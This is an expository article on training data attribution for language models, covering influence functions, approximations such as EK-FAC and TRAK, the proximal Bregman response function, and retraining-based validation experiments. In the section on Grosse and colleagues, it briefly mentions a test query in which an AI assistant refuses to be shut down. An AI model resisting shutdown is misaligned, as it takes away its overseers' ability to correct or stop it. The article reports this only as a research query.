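# Testing data attribution in large language models against counterfactual retraining

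## Data attribution and the retraining it predicts

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does, such as a language model giving a factual answer, writing a line of code or refusing to help. The output being traced is called the query, and an attribution method gives each training example an attribution score for that query. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a query and a training set of $N$ examples and returns $N$ real numbers. Developers use these scores to find mislabeled or poisoned data, decide which data to keep, and trace a fact to the documents the model learned it from. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds another possible use, paying data owners for their contributions.

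If an attribution score correctly credits a document with contributing to an answer, a model trained without that document should be less likely to give that answer. Retraining the model without the document would test this prediction, but almost nobody can afford to do so for large language models. Researchers have therefore built tests that need less computation, though these do not all measure the same thing.

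A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, and a large model has billions of them. A training example is one piece of text from which the model learns, usually a document or a fixed-length sequence cut from one. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicted it, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. To train a model, a developer takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

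Developers train large language models in stages. During pretraining, which is long and expensive, the model learns from a huge general corpus, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. The difference matters here mainly because a research group can afford to fine-tune a small model hundreds of times, while most groups can't afford even one extra pretraining run of a large model.

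### The counterfactual question

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is how the model's output on the query would differ if the model had trained without that example. Computing it exactly for a whole training set takes one retraining per example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. A corpus of a billion documents would thus need a billion pretraining runs, each using about as much compute as the original. Experimenters would also have to repeat each run and average the results, because two runs on identical data produce different models when their seeds differ (the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data).

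Attribution for a group predicts what would happen if all of its members were missing at once. This is often more interesting than the effect of removing a single member, because corpora contain repetition. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the example of Marie Curie's birthplace, which dozens of differently worded articles may state. Suppose forty articles state it and any one of them would be enough to teach it. Then each article has a leave-one-out effect of about zero, but a model trained without any of the forty would not know the fact.

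There are also far more groups than examples. A set of $N$ examples has $2^N$ subsets, which is more than a million for twenty examples. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages an example's contribution over all of these subsets, and Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, judge the exact computation infeasible even for tiny datasets. A related method, the datamodel, needs less computation. It trains on a random sample of subsets, then fits a linear regression that predicts the query's output from which examples were present. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as accurate but often impractical, because a good fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs.

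Nearly all methods therefore score a group by summing its members' scores. Shapley values and datamodels are additive by construction, and Park and colleagues note that influence functions are implicitly additive too, because they rest on a first-order approximation. The sum can be wrong for a group like the forty articles on Marie Curie, where each article's effect is roughly zero and so the predicted total is also roughly zero.

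### The influence function

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. It calculates how the trained parameters would start to change if an example's weight in the training loss were reduced very slightly, then extrapolates to removing the example entirely.

Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize the average loss

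$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. Setting $\epsilon=-1/N$ exactly cancels the term for $z$ and amounts to training without it. Call the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

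Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The result contains the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

Removal means $\epsilon=-1/N$, and multiplying by that gives the estimated shift of the parameters, $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$. What remains is to translate a shift of the parameters into a change of the loss on the query $q$. By the chain rule, that takes a dot product with the query's own gradient:

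$$\text{change in query loss on removing } z\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^\star)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pushed the parameters during training. The inverse Hessian converts this into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat and smaller where it curves sharply. The query gradient picks out the part of that change that affects the query. This all assumes that the model is at a unique minimum of its training loss, which is not true of language models.

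Signs cause a good deal of confusion, so it is worth fixing them. Drop the factor $1/N$, which is the same for every example, and let the attribution score be

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta^\star)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

A positive score then means that the example helped, because the loss on the query would go up without it, and a negative score means that the example hurt. Park and colleagues also give helpful examples positive scores. Zhu and Cangelosi report the derivative with respect to $\epsilon$, which has a minus sign in front, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, also keep the minus sign, and they describe influence as the effect of adding a sequence to the training set. To first order, adding and removing a sequence have equal and opposite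 effects, so choosing one over the other makes no substantive difference.

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, illustrates the formula. It estimates the mean of the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 under the squared loss $(x-\theta)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta=6$. Refitting without the 12 lowers the estimate to 4, so the true change is −2. At $\theta=6$, the gradient of the loss on 12 is $-2(12-6)=-12$ and the Hessian is 2, so the influence function predicts a change of $\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{2}\times(-12)=-1.5$.

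The predicted change has the right direction but is a quarter too small. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 12, the best estimate is $6+6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, and the influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at $\epsilon=0$. Equivalently, deleting the 12 removes a quarter of the curvature, but the formula still uses the curvature of all four numbers. Replacing the Hessian of 2 with 1.5, the Hessian of the remaining three terms, makes the prediction exactly −2. This correction is called a one-step Newton update. For the mean of $N$ numbers the shortfall is one part in $N$, so it hardly matters with a large dataset, and the errors of influence functions in language models have other causes.

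Suppose the query is the number 3, on which the loss is 9 when $\theta=6$. The query gradient is 6, so the training example 12 gets a score of $6\times\frac{1}{2}\times(-12)=-36$. The negative score means that the 12 increased the query's loss. Dividing the score by four, the number of training examples, gives a predicted change in that loss of −9 if the 12 is removed. The actual change is −8, from 9 to 1. The training example 2 gets a score of +24, which means that it reduced the query's loss. Adding the predicted effects of removing the 2 and the 12 gives a shift in the estimate of $1-1.5=-0.5$. The actual shift is −1, because the mean of the remaining examples, 4 and 6, is 5.

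In a language model, the same arithmetic has two problems. The Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The formula also needs a separate gradient for every training example under consideration. Grosse and colleagues reduce the work somewhat by first multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Hessian, which they need to do only once per query. The dot product with each training gradient then takes little compute.

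### The methods

Surveys classify attribution methods in different ways. Much of the difference between gradient-based methods is in how they handle the inverse Hessian, and the simplest approach is to omit it.

Gradient similarity scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's (Grad-Dot), or by the cosine of the angle between them (Grad-Cos). The best-known version, TracIn, estimates how much training on an example reduced the loss on the query. When training takes a step on example $z$ with step size $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, and the loss on the query falls by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these falls over the run, in practice over a handful of checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). The sum describes one particular run, and Deng and colleagues point out that it is a different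 quantity from the change that would follow if the example had been absent. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, and developers of language models generally use other optimizers.

EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but approximates it so that it fits in memory. It builds on K-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block of curvature per layer. Within a layer, the gradient is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so two small matrices can replace the block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and the two small matrices have a million each. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one, which makes the approximation more accurate with little extra computation. Grosse and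 colleagues used it for models of up to 52 billion parameters, restricted to the multilayer-perceptron layers. They approximated the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a substitute for the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant (damping) so that the inverse exists.

Comparisons also include two other ways of handling the inverse. LiSSA, the older one, approximates it by repeatedly multiplying by the Hessian, often thousands of times, and each multiplication takes at least as much compute as a gradient. DataInf inverts a simple matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, whereas the exact calculation averages first and then inverts.

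Projection methods shrink the gradients themselves. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces billions of entries to tens of thousands while roughly preserving dot products. A curvature matrix of that size is small enough to invert directly. TRAK also measures the model's output by the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, treats the network as if it were linear around its trained parameters, and averages over several trained models to reduce noise. LoGra projects the inputs and the output gradients of each layer separately, which takes much less compute than projecting the whole gradient. TrackStar, designed for pretraining corpora, rescales each gradient entry by its typical size, projects the gradient, applies an approximate curvature correction and finally scales every gradient to length one. Its score is then a cosine, so an example cannot rank high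 merely because its gradient is long, but the score also no longer estimates how much the loss would change. These methods are attractive because the compressed gradients can be stored on disk and reused. Each new query then requires only its own gradient and the dot products with the stored ones.

SOURCE and MAGIC use information from the training run as well as the finished model. MAGIC attaches a weight to every training example and differentiates the query's loss with respect to those weights, working backwards through every step of training. The derivative is exact for that run and needs no approximate Hessian, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example is still an extrapolation. SOURCE takes less computation because it divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. Both methods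 need checkpoints from the middle of training. Companies that publish model weights often release only the final ones, as Quirke and colleagues observe of Llama and Qwen, so with those models outsiders can apply these methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

Two baselines use no gradients. Representation similarity, or RepSim, compares the model's internal activations for the training example with those for the query. Yu and colleagues take the activations from the final layer at the last token. BM25 is a standard search-engine score that counts the words two texts share, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. It does not use the model, so it would give identical rankings for two different models trained on the same corpus. Neither baseline estimates a change in loss, and no derivation links either to retraining. They are useful comparisons because they need little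 compute, and a method that has to compute a gradient for every document in a corpus ought to do better than counting shared words.

### The kinds of test

The most direct tests retrain the model on changed data and compare the outcome with the attribution scores. Retraining large models for this purpose is prohibitively expensive, as Yu and colleagues say, and many researchers instead use retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks the documents known to support an answer above the rest. These tests only work when the supporting documents are known. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) says they are not known for open-ended text, because one generated sentence may mix facts and style from many sources. The paper instead uses the tail-patch test, which trains the finished model a little further on the retrieved examples, and validates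 that test by retraining from scratch. Researchers can also compare the scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), a local change in the trained model that influence functions approximate, rather than the result of full retraining.

| Test | What it treats as the truth | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Change in the query's output when one example is missing | One training run per example tested, multiplied by the number of seeds |
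| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Ranking of the outputs of models retrained on random subsets | 100 to 500 training runs by the estimate of Park and colleagues; the same models serve every method |
| Removal of the top-ranked examples | Damage to the query's output after retraining without them | At least one training run per method and per number of examples removed |
| Agreement with the PBRF | Local change in the finished model when one example gains weight | A further optimization from the finished parameters for each example |
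| Fact tracing | Documents known to state the fact | No retraining, but labeled documents, or a fine-tuning run on invented facts |
| Tail-patch test | Change in the query's probability after a little more training on a retrieved example | As little as one training step per example |

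## Theory: what an influence function estimates

The influence function matches leave-one-out retraining when training has a single best solution and reaches it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets both conditions, and the two agree closely there. Neural networks meet neither condition, and researchers who compared influence functions with retraining in them found poor agreement. Basu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the estimates are fragile.

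The loss of a neural network is not convex, meaning it is not shaped like a single bowl. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data equally well with many parameter settings, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started. Near such a setting, the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in these flat directions is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse.

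Training also stops before it reaches a minimum, because going further would take too much compute and could lead to overfitting. The derivation assumes a gradient of zero, but the gradient is not zero where training stops. The Hessian there can even have negative curvature in some directions.

Damping with a small constant $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible, but it is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ to the training objective, where $\theta^s$ is the vector of trained parameters. The estimate therefore describes a model held close to $\theta^s$, whereas a retrained model can end up far from it.

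### Five steps from retraining to the formula

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of these departures contributes. They started from full retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence function. For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples separately and measured how far each change moved the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distances for a small image classifier and a tiny two-layer Transformer language model trained on news text. The scale of the outputs differs between networks, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

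| Step | What changes | Image classifier (FashionMNIST) | Transformer (Penn Treebank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training resumes from the finished parameters, not from the original starting weights | 2.968 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the parameters near the finished ones | 0.385 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | An objective that preserves the model's current predictions replaces the training loss | 0.408 | 61.7 |
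| Linearization error | A straight-line approximation replaces the true solution of that objective | 0.000 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate algorithm (LiSSA) replaces the exact matrix inverse | 0.007 | 3.3 |

Bae and colleagues use "error" only for linearization and the solver, where a calculation doesn't exactly match the quantity it is meant to compute. They call the other three differences "gaps" because each comes from replacing the original question with a slightly different one. The gaps make up over 99% of the summed distance for the image classifier and about 95% for the Transformer. For logistic regression, all five distances are zero to three decimal places.

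The non-convergence gap, the least intuitive of the five, arises when training stops before the model reaches its best value. Suppose again that a model estimates the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12, but training stops at 5 instead of 6. If training resumes without the 12, the estimate falls to 4, a change of −1. With all four numbers, it would rise to 6. The −1 therefore combines +1 from longer training with −2 from removing the 12. An influence function computed at 5 gives −1.75, which is much closer to the effect of removing the 12. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect.

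They also varied the conditions for a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Training for longer shrank the non-convergence gap, and wider layers reduced the linearization error. More damping made the solver and the linearization more accurate but widened the proximity gap, which moved the target further from retraining. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap, which makes predictions about groups less reliable.

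### The proximal Bregman response function

If the gaps are changes of question, it should be possible to write down the question that remains. Bae and colleagues did this with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They built an objective for which the finished parameters are already optimal, however early training stopped, and then perturbed it. With the sign convention used so far, in which $\epsilon=-1/N$ means removal, the PBRF is

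$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output on training input $x_i$. The function $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output $y$ has moved from the old output $y^s$. Writing $\ell_i(y)$ for the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output,

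$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

This is the height of the loss curve at $y$ above its tangent at $y^s$. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, though not in the parameters, so for them this height is never negative. For squared error it equals $(y-y^s)^2$. For the loss of a language model, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. The correct answers cancel out in both cases, so the first term penalizes any change in the predictions, including an improvement, and this removes the effect of longer training.

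When $\epsilon$ is negative, the middle term, $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, lowers the objective as the loss on the removed example rises. The last term is the damping, which is now an explicit part of the objective. In the running example, without damping, the PBRF moves the estimate from 5 to about 2.67, a change of −2.33. The influence function gives a change of −1.75, which is a quarter smaller in magnitude, and the difference is the linearization error.

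At $\epsilon=0$ the finished parameters minimize the objective, because the divergence and the penalty are both zero there. The steps of the classical derivation then go through, and they give

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s),\qquad G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i^{\top}C_iF_i .$$

The matrix $F_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The ordinary Hessian has another term, from the curvature of the network itself, but in the PBRF this term is multiplied by a gradient that is zero at $\theta^s$. $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight the data for steering a model's activations, also notes that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact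 influence for the PBRF, not an approximate influence for retraining.

Experiments by Bae and colleagues support this reading. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, they correlated the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes. The Pearson correlation was 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from the original starting weights, and −0.28 to 0.51 with training resumed from the finished model. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, from 0.52 to 0.99. Results were similar for small regression networks. For the Transformer, Bae and colleagues report the five distances but no correlations. Chance could also explain much of the low correlation with retraining, because they tested only 20 deletions per network and retrained once for each.

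In a further experiment, Bae and colleagues found closer agreement between influence functions and real retraining. They resumed training twice from the finished model, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference to cancel out the effect of longer training. On four datasets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single resumed run. The test uses the ordinary training loss, so influence functions do seem to capture some of the real effect of removing an example from the later part of training.

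### What Grosse and colleagues checked

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as the ground truth when they extended influence functions to language models. They did not retrain any model without selected examples, because retraining takes a lot of compute and because, following Bae and colleagues, they did not expect influence functions to match the result. They tested small networks on two regression datasets and three image datasets, then a language model with 810 million parameters. For each of ten test examples on the small networks and five queries on the language model, they computed scores for 500 random training examples and correlated them with the PBRF. The queries included one about inflation and one in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down.

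EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as the much slower LiSSA did, and both did better than gradient similarity on every task. Grosse and colleagues plot the correlations and give the order of the methods in the text, but they don't report the values there. The result for the language model also depends on an approximate ground truth, because computing the PBRF requires solving a difficult optimization problem. They could solve it accurately for the small networks, but could only approximate the solution for the language model, using a large number of optimizer steps.

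No PBRF comparison covers their models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. To save memory on the largest model, they simplified EK-FAC further by splitting each layer's curvature matrices into two blocks. They compared this simplification with full EK-FAC on the 810-million-parameter model and found a slight loss of correlation. Their findings about generalization in the 52-billion-parameter model thus rest on a numerical check done on a model about a sixtieth of its size.

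They acknowledge that they tested how well their scores match the PBRF, but not how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. They expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out a computation) or a large-scale reorganization of the model's internal representations. The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters, so it cannot represent learning in which several weight matrices must change together.

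### Predicting a distribution of models

A different response to the failed derivation is to keep retraining as the target and describe it more carefully. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the model produced by each training run, with its own seed, as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset. Distributional attribution aims to predict how removing an example would change this distribution, and therefore the distribution of the model's output on a query.

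An example's influence can then mean several things, depending on how one compares the distributions of outputs with and without it. Mean influence is the difference between their averages. Variance influence is the change in variance between runs. Wasserstein influence measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it responds to changes in both the average and the variance. In a toy regression, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

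These measures can give very different rankings. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained small networks on random subsets of the data and compared the most influential 10% of subsets under each measure. The lists by mean and by variance overlapped by 8% on a regression dataset and 11% on handwritten digits, about the overlap expected by chance.

Influence functions come out of this framework without any assumption of convexity. Let $r$ be the rate at which the parameters change as the weight of example $z$ is reduced. Both the parameters and $r$ evolve during training. If the training steps are very small, $r$ follows

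$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-H(\theta)\,r+\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The first term is the pull of the training loss back toward the minimum, and the second is the push that the example no longer supplies. As training proceeds, $r$ settles where $Hr=\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so $r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Multiplying by $1/N$ for full removal gives the same shift as the classical derivation. The argument needs only the minimum that this run approaches, so the loss may have others.

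The full theorem requires that the run converge to a local minimum, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and that the removed example's gradient have no component in the flat directions there. The inverse then covers only the directions with curvature. Influence functions cannot predict any shift in the parameters along the flat directions, but in a regression experiment this missing part barely affected the query. In the same experiment, the correlation between influence functions and the exact derivative through training rose to about 0.9 late in training.

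A second theorem assumes that the trained parameters are drawn at random, with low-loss settings more likely. In the limit where only the lowest-loss settings remain, moving each model by its influence function is the best small adjustment for approximating models trained with slightly less weight on a training example. The result requires the example's loss to be the same at all of those settings.

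Both theorems assume convergence instead of convexity, but developers of language models usually stop training before it converges. In the experiments, which use small networks, only differentiation through the whole training run captured changes in variance, and it needs far more computation. Influence functions with approximate Hessians can also rank the examples well while their estimates of effect size are wrong by a large factor, which a test based on ranks would not detect.

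### The dispute over the right target

If influence functions estimate the PBRF, a low correlation with retraining does not show that they are inaccurate. Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative gold standard. It is well defined even for a network that has not finished training, and researchers can use it to test whether a new solver or Hessian approximation is an improvement. They also argue that the usual applications do not need exact leave-one-out effects. In one test, they gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits and ranked the examples by their influence on themselves. Checking the top 20% by PBRF score found over 80% of the mislabeled digits, and influence functions also did much better than random checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the PBRF as a classical remedy for the poor performance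 of the original formula.

People who use attribution mostly want to know what removing data would do. A developer who finds poisoned documents will delete them and train a new model without them. The PBRF instead starts from a model that has already learned from the documents and raises its loss on them while holding its other predictions in place. These two procedures may not give similar models, especially if the documents mattered early in training.

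Agreement with the PBRF is also weak evidence that attribution scores identify the right training data. The influence function is by construction the linear approximation of the PBRF, so comparing them can reveal only linearization and solver errors. The comparison is a good test of numerical accuracy, and gradient similarity failed it, but a method could pass perfectly and still attribute a behavior to the wrong documents. The mislabeled digits don't show whether the attributions are right either, because the correct labels were known and the result could be scored without either counterfactual.

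The three main papers in this argument share a co-author, Roger Grosse, but take slightly different positions. The 2022 and 2023 papers treat the PBRF as the quantity that influence functions approximate. The 2025 paper describes predicting the outcome of retraining as the underlying goal, and presents its theorems as more faithful to that goal than the PBRF interpretation. It calls leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example changes the distribution of models very slightly and the variation between seeds hides the change. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects rose from near zero to almost 0.9. That experiment used a small regression network and differentiated through the whole training run, so it shows that leave-one-out effects are predictable but not that influence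 functions predict them in a language model.

Influence functions may have problems other than noise. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found that most of the doubtful assumptions behind influence functions can be repaired, but not the assumption that the parameters stay close when the data changes slightly. The predictive power of influence functions fades as training goes on, even when training is deterministic. They illustrated this with an image network and BERT, an early language model. The two results are compatible if single runs drift apart unpredictably while their average shifts predictably, but nobody has shown this for large language models. Schioppa and colleagues could still use the scores to correct wrong predictions with a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples.

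Even "retraining without the example" can be ambiguous when a model generates some of its own training data, as language models do in reinforcement learning. Removing an early example changes the model, which would then have generated different data to learn from. One can hold the later data fixed or let the changed model generate it afresh. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives an example in which the effect of removal has opposite signs in the two cases. He also proves that, in general, no amount of information about the fixed-data effect is enough to recover the effect with regenerated data.

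This ambiguity does not arise in ordinary pretraining on a fixed corpus, and retraining is the right test of a claim about how the data affected the model. But retraining must produce a change larger than the noise. Removing many examples at once makes the change larger, but it also makes the linear approximation less accurate.

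## Retraining without a single example

The most literal test of an attribution score is leave-one-out retraining. Even with enough computation for the extra runs, the small effect of removing one example among thousands is hard to distinguish from the large changes caused by a new random seed.

In experiments from *MathaMAGICal* (2026) on language models with 152 million parameters, removing a random 1% of the text blocks from a stretch of training changed the loss on held-out text only slightly. The standard deviation of the change was between 0.08% and about 1.1% of the loss. A single block is a small part of that 1%, so removing it should usually have a much smaller effect.

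K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much the randomness of training changes leave-one-out effects. They trained small image classifiers on roughly a thousand handwritten characters, then retrained without each example in turn to find its exact effect. They repeated the procedure with the same examples in a different order. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.11 for digits and 0.004 for letters. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 17% for digits and 10% for letters, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing only the initial weights disrupted the effects just as much. K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out effects cannot serve as a gold standard, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues think averaging over enough runs can recover them.

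How many runs depends on the ratio of noise to signal. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write $\lambda$ for the variance in the query's output that comes from the seed, divided by the variance that comes from changing the data. If an experimenter averages $R$ runs for each version of the data, a method with a true correlation of $\rho$ will appear to have a correlation of

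$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For GPT-2 trained on random subsets of a small Wikipedia dataset, they estimate $\lambda$ at 0.39, so even one run per subset would lower the correlation by only 15%. The effect of removing a single example is much harder to measure. Suppose those subsets are random halves of the data and the effects of examples add up. Then the variance between subsets is about $N/4$ times the variance between single removals. With 1,024 examples, that factor is 256, and $\lambda$ for single removals is about 100. One run per removal would shrink a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.08, and fifty runs would raise it only to 0.46. This is a rough calculation, but on these assumptions the number of runs needed per example grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

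Pairing the runs reduces the noise. The experimenter trains the model with and without the example, using the same initial weights and data order, then subtracts one result from the other. Much of the seed's effect cancels out, as long as the two runs stay close together.

### Fifty removals from GPT-2

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) combined pairing with averaging over seeds. LoRIF is their attribution method and is closely related to LoGra. It stores each projected gradient in compressed form, which allows larger projections, and keeps only the main directions of the curvature.

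They tested both methods on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), using 1,024 training sequences from Wikipedia articles in the WikiText-103 dataset. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 of the sequences at random, so that the test wouldn't be limited to examples that one of the methods ranks highly. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 more with a different chosen sequence left out of each, for a total of 2,550 runs. The 51 models for a seed started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. Removing a sequence reduced its batch from eight sequences to seven and left the other batches unchanged.

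For each of 487 held-out query passages, Li and colleagues averaged the measured effects and the attribution scores over the 50 seeds, then compared how the two ranked the 50 removals. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

This is direct evidence that methods based on influence functions can predict leave-one-out effects in a language model, though not very precisely. If the effects follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that the method puts two randomly chosen removals in the right order about 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be noise that remains after 50 seeds. Li and colleagues don't report how well the effects from half of the seeds match those from the other half, which would show how high a correlation any method could reach.

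The 95% confidence intervals for both correlations are narrow, at about 0.012 on either side, but they reflect only the choice of queries. A different set of 50 removals could shift both correlations by more than that. The experiment also compares just two closely related methods, so it can't show whether gradient similarity or a count of shared words would have done as well. Each sequence was about a thousandth of the training set, which is a million times the share of one document in a corpus of a billion.

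In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained on all 232,585 sequences. For each of ten queries, they removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked group of sequences and retrained with three seeds per group. The table gives the average change in the query's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

| Sequences removed | Highest-ranked by LoRIF | Highest-ranked by LoGra | Lowest-ranked by LoRIF | Lowest-ranked by LoGra |
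|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Both methods predicted the direction of the change correctly. The larger removals are harder to interpret, because a model with 25% less data also trained for 25% fewer steps, and the comparison includes no random groups of the same size. Shorter training could explain part of the rise in perplexity, though it is a less natural explanation for the falls. Removing the 128 sequences raised perplexity by almost 0.9, even though they are only 0.06% of the data and the lost steps hardly matter. Per sequence, that is about thirty times the effect of removing the top 25%, which is expected if the rankings put the most useful text first. The two methods differ little. LoRIF's advantage is statistically clear for the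 highest-ranked sequences only when 25% of the data is removed, and for the lowest-ranked ones when 1% or more is removed.

### One row of one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured what a single example does to a model during pretraining. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, again with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run had 9,536 steps, with a 256-row batch at each step. At step 200 they replaced one row of the batch with a fixed text containing a 194-token passage.

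The passage came in three versions. The first was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. The second described an invented session pianist, Gizmo Harrington, and the third was a string of random keyboard characters. A fourth group of runs, the "twins", kept the original row. Each group had eight seeds. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until the replacement and deterministic afterward, so the replaced row caused every later difference between them.

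The models did learn the passages. To separate the effect of a passage from that of the rest of the row, Speck and Shepard compared models trained on one prose passage with models trained on the other. Fifty steps after training on a passage, models had a lower loss on it than those trained on the other passage, by 0.039 for the invented account and 0.044 for the true one. The difference appeared in all eight seeds and amounts to about 4% more probability per token.

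By the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093, neither distinguishable from zero. The experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.025 for the invented passage, so it would probably have detected one of the original size. For the true passage, the detection limit was 0.079, nearly twice the original effect, so some or all of that effect could have remained undetected.

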